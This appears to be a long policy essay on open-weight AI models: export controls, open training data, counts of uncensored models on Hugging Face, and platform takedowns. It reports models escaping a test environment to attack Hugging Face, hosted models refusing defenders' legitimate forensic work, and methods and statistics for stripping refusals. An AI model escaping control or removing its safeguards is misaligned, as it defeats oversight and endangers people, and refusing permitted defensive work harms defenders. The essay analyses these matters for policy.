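In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused a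 large part of the work.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attacker's data and the stolen credentials stayed in-house. The intruder was a group of OpenAI's models that had escaped a test environment. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face had started using open-source models to reconstruct the attack before the two companies made contact. In this incident, the safeguards on hosted models hindered the defender, while the attack came from the models of a developer that keeps its best models on its own servers. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, but it did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards.

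The case supports open weights more directly than it supports unofficial copies. The GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face named comes from Z.ai's own account, so a rule allowing only official versions would not have prevented this investigation. If the official GLM-5.2 had also refused, the investigators would have needed an altered model, and the rule would have seriously hindered them.

### What an official-only rule would cost

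Today's licences mostly allow unofficial copies, so a real official-only rule would have to be stricter. It might allow only the developer to publish versions of the model. A university could then adapt a model to Welsh for its own use but not share the result, and the next university would have to repeat the work. People with small computers would depend on the developer to publish compressed versions. Amazon does this for Ergo, but a developer with no commercial interest in home users might not. Security testers could still make private alterations, but each team would have to check its own.

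A stricter rule could also forbid private changes. It would stop the university from changing models at all, but someone who altered one at home would be unlikely to be caught.

Either rule would improve safety somewhat. If large websites removed altered models, a curious person would find fewer of them, and q would rise above zero. But the safety gain has to outweigh the lost uses, and it shrinks if people can remove refusals themselves in ten minutes.

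A narrower rule could require websites to remove only models that someone has stripped of safeguards. This would spare the Welsh model and the laptop copy. But websites would need a reliable way to recognise stripped models, and Messenger's detection tool is not yet accurate enough. The rule would also need an exception for authorised security work, and websites might struggle to check who qualifies.

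### What the law can still reach

The remaining possibility is that governments supply the control developers lose. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (September 2026) that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage where someone identifiable has to act, so a government has someone to regulate.

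The weights themselves are a poor point of control. American export rules do not apply to "published" software and technology. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that a January 2025 rule on model weights therefore did not cover open-weight models. It would have covered a model derived from one only if the further training took more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25% of the amount used for the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. By the European Commission's approximation, even the lower of those limits would mean training a model with 405 billion weights on another 10 trillion fragments of text. Removing refusals takes far less training, so the rule would not have covered a typical altered model even if the government had enforced it.

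Hosted access is easier to control, as the US government's June order demonstrated, though the legal basis for controlling it is uncertain. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is an open question whether a company has "exported" anything when a foreign user sends a prompt and receives a reply. The order interrupted access to models whose weights Anthropic had never published, while anyone abroad could download GLM-5.2.

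China has proposed nearly the reverse. On 16 October 2026 it published draft export controls that cover some advanced models, with thresholds that include two trillion weights. Shivam writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the controls would not cover access through websites and apps. They would apply to the developer before it releases the weights, when control is still possible. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies had to start registering exports immediately, although it was unclear what counts as exporting a model. The draft did not stop Moonshot from publishing the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks later.

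Controls on publishing also have drawbacks. An article in Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to check their users' identities, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

After publication, governments can still regulate the companies around a model. They can order a website to remove files, require a cloud company to check its customers, or penalise a business that deploys an unsafe copy. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* argues more generally that each rule should target whoever controls the relevant decision. The essay accepts that irreversibility is the strongest argument for blocking a release, but would allow a block only where product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. However, none of the companies above can stop someone from using a small altered model that is already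 on their home computer.

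## The case for publishing training data and code as well

Some developers accept that they cannot control downloaded weights but still reject measure (b), which is to withhold the training data and code. They argue that secrecy mainly hinders the researchers who could find a model's faults. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, made this case in 2024 when it released OLMo. Along with the weights, it published the training code, a dataset of about 2.7 trillion text fragments called Dolma, and more than 500 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different moments in training.

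Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, argued that openness is essential for understanding what language models can do and where they fail. They admitted that people might use the models harmfully, but expected openness to also speed up research on preventing harm. They added that comparable models were already available under very permissive licences, so a stricter licence for their OLMo models "would not remove the overall risk in the field".

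A group of Swiss public institutions led by ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus 1.5 in October 2026, in two sizes with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) commit to publishing the model's data, code, recipes and values as well as its weights. The recipes are the settings and the order of the training steps. The values are a written charter of principles for the model's behaviour, so a business that disagrees with a principle can see what to change and retrain the model.

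The best-known formal definition of open-source AI does not require developers to publish all their training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published this AI definition in October 2024. Developers must release the weights, the code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but they can keep data private if they have no right to share it.

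### What outsiders can do with data and code

Someone who has only the weights can see that a model misbehaves but can't search its training data for the cause. Xu and colleagues noticed that an early version of Apertus 1.5 occasionally recited instructions nobody had given it, or described unrelated images in the same stock wording. They traced both faults to a public collection of image captions, some of which still contained pieces of the prompt used to generate them. These outputs were odd rather than harmful, and the developers did the tracing themselves, but an outsider who saw a harmful output could search the same data.

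Searching the training data can also fail to explain a model's behavior. The finished Apertus models sometimes claim that another company made them, especially in less common languages. Xu and colleagues checked the data from the later stages of training and found no text that conveyed another company's identity, which ruled out the obvious explanation. They now suspect that the cause is text written by other models, because a model can pick up traits from such text even after someone has removed every explicit mention of those traits.

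Access to data also lets people look for illegal material. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public index of images that developers used to train image generators, included links to child sexual abuse material. Its publisher took the index offline. Outsiders could not have run this check on a private collection. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did no comprehensive scan of their images for sexual or violent content and mostly relied on the original publishers' filtering. They list every dataset, so others can do the scan. Researchers could also search for poisoned data, which an attacker plants to give a model a hidden behaviour, although a careful attacker would make it look ordinary.

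Published training data also lets outsiders check whether a model saw a test's questions during training. Before training OLMo, Groeneveld and colleagues removed every document that shared a paragraph with Paloma, a test of how well a model predicts text from 585 domains, but they could not do the same for models with private data. After similar additional training, OLMo scored 46.2% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and Meta's Llama 2 scored 50.7%. Groeneveld and colleagues suggested that Llama 2 may have scored higher because its training data contained MMLU questions, as Meta had reported, and because the additional training suited Llama models better. Outsiders can't work out how much each reason contributed, because they can't search Llama 2's data for the questions.

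The same problem affects safety tests. A model trained to refuse the exact requests in a test may look safer than it is. Xu and colleagues used only three of their safety tests to guide the later training of Apertus 1.5 and kept the others for checking the result. Outsiders can search the published data for questions from those other tests, although this wouldn't show whether the developers had looked at the scores during training. Companies rarely make such a search possible. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

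Researchers who have the code as well as the data can repeat an experiment and change one part of it. Late in the main training of Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues mixed in a small number of sample instructions with good answers, which improved the model's maths, coding and ability to follow instructions. When they repeated these samples five times, the scores rose further, but the model behaved less safely because it had over-learned the few examples of refusals. They kept the smaller amount. Another group could now test whether adding more varied refusals would solve the problem.

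That experiment would cost a fair amount, though a university could afford it. For the smaller model, this phase of training took 21 hours on 256 machines with four chips each:

21 × 256 × 4 ≈ 21,500 chip-hours

That would cost about $43,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Repeating the two earlier phases as well would cost roughly ten times as much, so it helps that the Apertus developers publish major checkpoints from the middle of training.

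Checkpoints also let researchers see when a behaviour appeared. On a set of requests that sound harmful but are mostly innocent, the smaller Apertus model refused 3.6% after learning to follow instructions and 81.5% by the end of training. Most of the increase came when the developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. They published the pairs and the checkpoints from before and after this step, so anyone can look for the examples that made the model so cautious. Some of the requests deserve a refusal, so the 81.5% overstates how often the model refuses wrongly.

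### Does one developer's restraint matter?

Groeneveld and colleagues' point about comparable models is a substitution argument. Someone who wants to misuse a model will pick the most useful one available. If an equally useful one is already public, then holding back another one barely inconveniences this person. In symbols, if U is how useful a model is to a misuser, a new release adds

max(0, U of the new model − U of the best model already available)

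Releasing OLMo probably added close to zero risk of misuse. The version with 7 billion weights averaged 69.3% on eight standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, compared with 70.5% for Llama 2 and 70.3% for Falcon, two models of the same size whose weights anyone could already download. These tests don't measure dangerous skills directly, but the scores give no reason to think that someone seeking to misuse a model would have preferred OLMo.

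Groeneveld and colleagues made this argument about licences. It applies to training data only if comparable data is also already public. For Apertus 1.5 it largely was, because Xu and colleagues trained only on openly available datasets. They added their selection, some datasets of their own and the code. Whether the selection and code would save a misuser much effort is a separate question. A developer with a private archive of virology experiments couldn't use the argument, because nobody could get the archive elsewhere.

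The argument also fails for a model that leads its class. Without Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, someone seeking to misuse a model would have had to settle for the next-best open-weight one. A model can also lead in one dangerous skill, or among models small enough for a home computer, without leading overall. On WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, the smaller Apertus 1.5 model scored 53.5%, while Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.5 9B scored 45.8%. The new release added about two points, because its predecessor, Apertus 1.0, was already public and scored 51.4%. A comparison with Qwen alone would overstate how much dangerous knowledge Apertus 1.5 added for people with modest hardware.

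Even when no single model stands out, the argument treats other developers' behaviour as fixed. Suppose five developers each have a model that is better than anything public. Each expects the other four to publish, concludes that its own restraint would achieve nothing, and publishes too. The misuser then has five better models, but would still be using last year's if all five developers had held back. An agreement between the developers, or a law that binds them all, could therefore achieve what none of them could alone. It would have to include Moonshot and Z.ai as well as Meta and Amazon, because a single developer that stayed out could supply everyone.

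### Full openness behind a gate

Apertus 1.5 has an official channel (measure a), but its developers reject secrecy (measure b). To download the weights from Hugging Face, people must accept an acceptable use policy. This gate records their consent and gives the developers a way to send them updates. It is much lighter than the manual review in GPT-SW3's first phase, and the Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone repost the weights without a gate. So the gate won't stop someone determined to misuse the model, but it can help businesses hear about fixes.

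Xu and colleagues warn that people can misuse released models at scale, and they judge a model partly by what it could do without its refusals. Before the release, they removed the refusals from each candidate version and tested how much the altered versions would help with weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse. They also gave the altered versions to outside evaluators. A single risk that was both serious and likely could have blocked the release.

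Apertus's developers conclude that the model's limited ability protects against deliberate misuse more than its training to refuse does. That is plausible for now, since they say fully open models still trail the best open-weight ones. But they are working to close this gap, and each improvement in ability will weaken the protection.

### Why companies keep their data private

Safety is one of several reasons for secrecy. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it declined to describe how it built its dataset. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, observed that companies often combine these reasons, claiming that disclosure would weaken their market position and endanger society.

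Copyright has since become another strong motive for withholding training data. Anthropic settled one lawsuit over its training data for $1.5 billion, and an author can prove a case more easily if the dataset is public. Privacy is also a reason to withhold data. Groeneveld and colleagues acknowledge that OLMo's training data probably contains personal information and copyrighted text, despite their efforts to remove both.

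In the 2025 edition of the Index, Wan and colleagues scored each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses, and the average was about 40 points. On five questions about the properties of the training data, such as its size and languages, the average was only 15%, and eight of the 13 companies scored nothing. Companies that published weights did not always disclose much else. Among those with open-weight flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points overall, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

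The average was 58 a year earlier, but the drop is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the old questions unchanged. They also left out universities and non-profits, so the scores don't cover developers like those of OLMo and Apertus.

If safety were the main motive, companies would be most secretive about information that could help someone misuse a model. Yet only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, and ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about their models' environmental impact. A figure for water consumption, for example, seems hard to misuse. A company worried only about misuse could also show its data to trusted auditors without publishing it. The Index gives a point for letting a third party see the data directly, and the published scores imply that at most two companies, IBM and Writer, earned it. Wan and colleagues attribute much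 of the variation to the companies' own choices. None of this proves that a particular company's safety concerns are insincere, but the claim that secrecy reduces misuse needs separate evidence.

The EU's AI Act requires partial disclosure. Providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Apertus developers have published one that follows the European Commission's template. A publisher or researcher can use a summary to learn what kinds of sources went into a model, but not to search for a particular sentence, test question or illegal image. A summary therefore can't replace the data for most of the research above.

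### Who does the checking?

Publishing a dataset lets people check it, but someone still has to do the work. Dolma contains about 4.4 billion documents. Reading them at one per second would take about 140 years, so any real inspection requires software and people with the time to use it. Groeneveld and colleagues published search tools for this purpose. LAION-5B had been public for about 21 months before the Stanford researchers reported what was in it, and during that time anyone could use it to train a model.

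Outsiders can also do much useful testing without the training data. A month before the release of Apertus 1.5, about 50 people from 15 organisations tested the weights. One of the organisations, OnPrem.ai, found that the larger model sometimes made up an outside tool's reply instead of waiting for it, and traced the fault to a wrong setting. The testers could have found the same kind of fault in an open-weight model whose training data was unpublished.

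Publishing the data also doesn't make a model better behaved. When Xu and colleagues tested models with a mixture of harmful requests and known tricks for getting around refusals, the smaller Apertus 1.5 model complied with 26.5% of them and the fully open OLMo 3 7B with 21.0%. Qwen3.5 9B, whose developer publishes only the weights, complied with 1.6%, so it would be a better choice for a casual user who wants a model that refuses harmful requests. Open data can improve safety later, if researchers learn something from it that improves other models.

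Some data is also harmful to publish. If a company trains on its customers' conversations, publishing that data would expose those customers. A developer that filters dangerous biology out of its training data would partly undo that work by publishing what it removed. Developers can withhold the harmful part and release the rest. Xu and colleagues do this with their manual safety tests. They keep the detailed criteria private, because a guide to judging how well a model helps attackers could itself help them, but they share the report on those tests with people who ask.

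## Whether altered copies displace official versions

An official release protects only the people who use it, so its value depends on how many people use another version instead. An altered model displaces an official one when its user would otherwise have run the official version, but not when the user wanted a model without refusals from the start and would otherwise have made one or gone without. The studies below can't distinguish these cases because they count models and downloads, mostly on Hugging Face, and don't follow users.

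### Two counts of uncensored models

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the research company 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face with 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 rejected 30% as irrelevant and labelled 3,471 as original uncensored models, whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals, and 8,164 as converted copies of such models. The rest were datasets and blends of several models.

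There are 2.4 converted copies for each original on average, but one producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, while the rest averaged about 1.9 each. At least 1,055 accounts made originals, and 61% of them made only one. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the converted copies. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after a tool released in late 2025 cut the work to a single command.

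10a Labs counted repositories, the folders where people publish models, so five conversions of one model count five times. Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how often those decisions were wrong.

A keyword search also misses models whose pages never mention refusals. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to find those too by inferring each model's status from its ancestry. Testing every model was impractical because Hugging Face had about 700,000 language models in June 2024, and installing them all on one machine, at ten minutes each, would have taken over 13 years.

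They collected 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets, and linked each one to whatever people had made from it by fine-tuning, blending, compressing or copying. Suppose a model's page says nothing about safety but names a training dataset full of toxic examples. The link to that dataset gives the model away. Lin and colleagues labelled a small part of this network by reading descriptions, and trained a program to predict the other labels. For each model v, the program computes a new summary from those of its neighbours u:

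new summary of v = Σ α(v,u) · W · h(u)

Here h(u) is a list of numbers that encodes the neighbour's page, W is a table of weights that the program learns, and α(v,u) is the share of attention it gives to that neighbour. The shares add up to 1. The program then classifies v from the result.

This method identified 11,598 uncensored models by July 2025. When Lin and colleagues hid a fifth of the labels at a time, the program classified 98.9% of the hidden models correctly, compared with 74% for keyword matching. But the labels came from developers' descriptions, so this test measures only agreement with those descriptions.

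They therefore ran 12 randomly chosen models for each of four ways of making an uncensored model, along with the models from which those were made. The program classified 84 models in the combined sample as uncensored and 22 as censored. Each model received 55 harmful requests, five from each of 11 categories. An answer counted as compliant if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases, and two language models also scored how harmful it was.

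The 84 models complied with 69% of the requests on average, and the 22 with 23%. Lin and colleagues concluded that all 84 were uncensored. This supports the method, although compressed copies make up three quarters of the full collection and only a quarter of the random picks. "Uncensored" is a matter of degree, since these models still refused nearly a third of the requests. Sokhansanj (2025), who profiled 8,608 uncensored models, found a similar compliance rate of 74.1%, according to 10a Labs.

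In the same test, fine-tuned models complied with 78% of the requests, compared with 21% for the models they came from. Compression changed the compliance rate only slightly, from 72% to 68%, so a compressed copy of an altered model stays altered.

### An official release at the top of the list

The most downloaded model on Lin and colleagues' list, with nearly 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1. It is an unaltered base model from Mistral AI, meaning one that has learned to continue text but has had no refusal training. Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, even if it never had any, while 10a Labs counts only models whose safeguards somebody deliberately removed.

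This changes the download totals a great deal. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in all. Seven of the ten most downloaded models are official releases from Mistral AI or EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Those seven account for 72.6 million:

179.3 million − 72.6 million = 106.7 million

At least 40% of the downloads of models listed as "uncensored" were of official versions. The altered models on the list account for at most the remaining 107 million downloads, because some of those may also be of official releases.

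An official version may therefore refuse very little, as Messenger also found when testing a Mistral model. Two of the seven are finished assistants that Mistral AI had trained to follow instructions, so the lack of refusals isn't confined to base models meant for developers. An altered version can also be another company's official release. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral AI model and released it as its own product, after which volunteers published 73 converted copies. To know whether a model has safeguards, a user has to look at how it behaves, whoever published it.

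Press reports give smaller counts because they rely on how uploaders label their models. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models made by abliteration, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 for July, using a slightly wider set of labels.

| Source | Date | What the source counts | Number |
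|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To July 2025 | Models without proper safeguards, including official ones and converted copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | 2025 | Uncensored models | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals with refusals deliberately removed, and their converted copies | 3,471 and 8,164 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
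| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged with any of three common labels | Over 6,500 |

10a Labs' two figures add up to 11,635, almost exactly Lin and colleagues' total. The match is a coincidence, since the two groups used different definitions and covered different periods.

### The missing denominator

None of these counts measures what share of people use altered models. To measure that, someone would have to compare downloads of the official version, unaltered conversions and altered copies of one model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, over the same months. None of the studies above does this.

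*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to answering this for converted copies. It uses Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025, counting each user at most once a day for each model, for a total of 2.2 billion downloads. Three communities that repackage other people's models received over 22% of recent downloads of models less than a year old. The largest had 16.4%, more than DeepSeek (9.6%) and Qwen (4.6%) combined. These shares include image models, so they don't apply directly to language models.

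In the same data, a compressed copy of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B received 1.0% of the year's downloads. Meta's own version received fewer, since it is missing from the top ten, where the last place had 0.8%. Convenience probably explains much of the difference. Longpre and colleagues also note that Meta now requires people to accept conditions before downloading Llama models. Someone who downloads a copy from another account may never see those conditions.

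Converted copies seem to displace official versions, at least for small models. The harm is limited as long as conversion preserves refusals. But people used to getting models from third parties have less reason to check whether a particular file came from an altered original.

Altered models' share of downloads can be roughly estimated. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading open-weight models, nearly all of them official releases. These had 339 million downloads by March 2025, and the Qwen and Llama families alone had 649 million by September. If the official total in July 2025 was between 339 million and a billion, Lin and colleagues' upper limit of 107 million downloads for altered models would be between a tenth and a quarter of all downloads, official and altered combined.

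The estimate could be too high or too low. Lambert and Brand filtered suspicious spikes out of their older data, while Lin and colleagues used Hugging Face's public totals. Lin and colleagues call their list a lower bound, and counting the models missing from it would raise the altered versions' share of downloads. Counting unaltered conversions, which belong in the total but appear in neither source, would lower it. Even at the top of the range, official versions had about three times as many downloads as altered ones.

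The estimate is also for mid-2025. Official downloads and the production of altered models have both grown quickly since then, with official downloads reaching 2.04 billion by March 2026. Altered models are most plentiful in the sizes that casual users choose. 10a Labs found that 41% of the uncensored models in its collection had between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that suits laptops and home graphics chips, and Lambert and Brand report that models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of all downloads.

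### What a download measures

Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. Lambert and Brand warn that automated software tests inflate the totals, especially for small models. Longpre and colleagues give the example of a popular program for running models, which fetches a small, outdated model every time its developers test a change. The totals can also understate use. A company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers adds only one download. Some people use an altered model without downloading anything. For example, 110 of the applications that 10a Labs found mention Telegram, a messaging service where users can chat with a bot.

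Using an altered model is also not necessarily harmful. Lin and colleagues sorted the models by advertised purpose. Publishers advertised about 30% for adult role-play, which is often sexual but also covers dark themes such as self-harm, and under 4% for offensive cybersecurity. Much sexual fiction about adults is legal, though the researchers also describe a role-play service that hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse.

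Both studies looked for applications built on uncensored models. 10a Labs found 1,643 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and its classifier labeled 25% of them explicitly malicious and the other 75% ambiguous. The malicious category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that exploits the absence of safeguards, which could include a good deal of fiction. Again, no human checked the results.

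Lin and colleagues examined a smaller set of 229 applications on GitHub, and two security specialists read each one. The specialists judged 14 malicious, or 6%, and considered most of the others benign. Eleven of the 14 offered adult role-play and three offered adult stories. One of the 14 also imitated Hitler and produced hate speech. The two teams searched at different times and used different criteria for "malicious", so neither percentage is a reliable estimate of malicious use. The applications may also have few users, since 10a Labs' 1,643 average about seven stars each (a star is GitHub's equivalent of a "like").

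Evidence of actual misuse remains thin. WXXI News calls it anecdotal and gives examples such as a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched an attack with an uncensored model. Such claims are hard to check, and they don't show whether the person could have got the same answers from an official version or a search engine.

### Licence breaches by paid services

To see whether businesses keep to licence terms, Lin and colleagues examined 52 websites that offered uncensored chat, role-play or hacking help. They identified the models each site ran by checking its settings, reading users' discussions and monitoring network traffic. The sites used 98 uncensored open-weight models between them. Of these models, 25 had licences that prohibited the sites' commercial use, and 25 of the 52 sites breached such a licence.

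The true rate of violations may be higher, because Lin and colleagues checked only the rules on commercial use. A site could follow those and still break an acceptable use policy. But they chose sites that advertised uncensored services, so the result is weak evidence about an ordinary company that builds a customer-service chatbot.

Finding the breaches took considerable work. One role-play service had renamed its models, apparently to hide where they came from. To enforce its licence, a developer would have to investigate each site in a similar way and then bring a legal claim, possibly in another country. The other 73 models had licences that allowed at least some commercial use, so commercial use alone would give their developers no claim.

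### Copies that outlast a removal

Meta lost control over who could have its first LLaMA models, and for what purpose, when they leaked outside its official channel. About a week after Meta announced the models in February 2023, somebody posted a file-sharing link to them on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but people who had the files went on sharing and modifying them. The leaked models had no refusal training for these people to remove.

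Lin and colleagues found that the number of new uncensored models per month began to rise in April 2023, just after the leak, and grew from 42 that month to 872 in March 2025. But most of this growth came after July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 officially and with terms attached. Llama became the most common base for uncensored models, accounting for 2,820 of those whose design Lin and colleagues could identify. Releasing Llama 2 officially didn't stop people from altering it. The leak may have mattered less than the excitement about chatbots that spring.

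GPT-4chan was an altered model that its maker trained on posts from the message board 4chan and published on Hugging Face in June 2022. After an outcry from researchers, Hugging Face restricted access and then disabled downloads. Copies continued to circulate elsewhere, but people who heard about the model now had to search for one instead of downloading it from Hugging Face.

More recently, one of the three accounts that made most of the converted copies disappeared from Hugging Face, some time after 10a Labs had collected its data. The account had published 936 of the copies, 11% of the total. 10a Labs says that the models persist as copies elsewhere, though it doesn't say how many of the 936 it found again. The claim is plausible because Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of their uncensored models, or 33%, on five other hosting platforms, whose pages listed Hugging Face as the source. Removing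 a model from Hugging Face doesn't remove those copies.

### How Hugging Face applies its policy

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that a model without refusals is not automatically banned, because its maker may not have designed it for any of these purposes. The developer of a widely used tool for removing refusals told him that the tool only turns a model into "an answering machine".

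Some publishers say their altered models are for offensive cyber use. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised this use. The same publisher's other altered models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users can download after accepting some conditions. A different publisher's version, described as built for offensive cybersecurity, also stayed up. Its makers claim to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one version and left the others.

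The difficulty of deciding what to ban can't fully explain this, because Hugging Face has also enforced clear rules unevenly. It forbids sexual images of real people made without their consent. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that the site had removed some tools for making such images after earlier press investigations, but that many others remained. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, the European non-profit AI Forensics found that only 3% of the online demonstrations it audited on the site checked their output at all. These were image tools, so the findings don't show how many altered language models Hugging Face would remove if it tried. They suggest that it acts mainly when someone complains, which is also how Lin and colleagues describe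 its moderation.

### Whether a few redistributors give platforms leverage

A platform, unlike a developer, can delete a file from the place where most people look for it. Three accounts made 52% of the converted copies, so 10a Labs argues that changes at the conversion stage would affect availability more than action against the many people who make the originals. The third account describes itself as part of the first one's team, so conversion is even more concentrated than that figure implies.

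Some evidence also suggests that convenience drives use. The number of new applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, months before the surge in new uncensored models. 10a Labs links it to the growth of a registry from which programmers can install a ready-to-run model with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications include that registry, and 30% of the applications use a single family of uncensored models, which the registry offers by default. Other things also changed in 2025, including the quality of small models. But if 10a Labs is right, the registry could affect hundreds of applications by removing one family from its catalogue.

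The three accounts' share of the copies doesn't show how many original models would be left without any converted copy if the accounts closed, and 10a Labs doesn't give that number. The lost copies would also be easy to replace, because converting a model takes little skill and Hugging Face offers a service that does it. The third account has published more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 are conversions of uncensored ones. Closing it would remove many harmless files, so Hugging Face would have to pick out individual models.

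Hugging Face could find many altered copies by their labels, but publishers would soon stop using those labels. Lin and colleagues' method would be harder to evade because it also uses a model's ancestry. Two smaller platforms promised to use the findings to improve their services. The method makes mistakes, though, and in testing it classed Meta's official Llama 3.2 1B as uncensored because the model's page included a warning about unpredictable output. A platform that automatically deleted models using the method could have taken down an official release with refusal training. Misleading descriptions would also defeat the method, since it relies on what publishers say about a model's origins.

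Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from mass distribution. Platforms can limit that distribution by taking copies down. A takedown delays a determined misuser by a few minutes or makes them search another site, but it may be enough to send a casual user back to the official version, particularly if the developer offers a convenient conversion of its own. 10a Labs could have tested this by checking whether downloads of the official versions rose after the account with 936 copies was closed, but it had stopped collecting data by then.

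## Whether withholding datasets and code reduces misuse

Takedowns deal with harmful models after someone has made them. Measure (b), withholding the training data and code, is supposed to make them harder to make in the first place. Someone who wants a harmful model can alter weights that are already public, at a cost A, or train a comparable model from scratch, at a cost B. If both would serve the purpose, this person will choose the cheaper one and pay

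min(A, B)

Training data and code mainly help people train a model from scratch, so withholding them makes that harder. This doesn't hinder misusers as long as adapting the released weights takes them less effort than training their own model.

### What the two routes cost

DeepSeek-V3 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It took two months and about $5.6 million to train, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for 2.8 million chip-hours. Matching the model would probably cost more, because the reported cost of a training run usually leaves out salaries, failed experiments and data collection.

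A is much smaller. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), a project to rebuild a later DeepSeek model, provides training instructions for a single machine with eight high-end chips. Using that machine for a whole day takes 192 chip-hours and costs $384 at the same price. Many alterations need less. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, describe fine-tuning datasets with only 817 and 1,000 examples, and the Financial Times removed the refusals from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. The ratio is

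B / A = 2,800,000 / 192 ≈ 14,600

This exaggerates the gap somewhat, because DeepSeek-V3 is too big to fine-tune fully on one such machine. Even if altering it took 50 times as much computing, A would be only about $19,000, roughly 1/290 of B.

Now suppose that publishing the data and code would save an imitator $3 million in data collection and failed experiments. B would be $5.6 million with publication and $8.6 million with secrecy. The misuser would pay $19,000 in both cases. In general, secrecy raises the misuser's cost by

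min(A, B with secrecy) − min(A, B with publication)

Withholding the datasets and code makes no difference if an imitator wouldn't spend enough to reproduce the model even with them. The imitator would still have to pay for the computing, which would cost millions of dollars for a model like this one.

The calculation assumes that an altered model can do what the misuser wants. This is reasonable when the alteration removes refusals, because the ability is still in the weights. It is less reasonable if the model never learned the ability, or if no public model is good enough for the purpose. The calculation also treats A as fixed, although some kinds of data would make alteration cheaper.

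### Where the data for an alteration comes from

Altering a model often requires data too, but a misuser doesn't have to get it from the model's developer. Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning EleutherAI's model GPT-J on millions of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is known for extremist content. He took the posts from a dataset that academics had published for research in 2020, covering three and a half years of the board. Kilcher then let the model post on the same board without telling users that they were talking to a machine.

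EleutherAI had published GPT-J's training data, the Pile. But Kilcher needed only the weights and the 4chan posts, which other people had published and EleutherAI couldn't have withheld, so he could have made the same model even if EleutherAI had kept the Pile secret.

Unlike offensive posts, good instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous are hard to find, and someone who wanted to fine-tune a model on such instructions might have no ready-made dataset to download.

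### Where secrecy could still help

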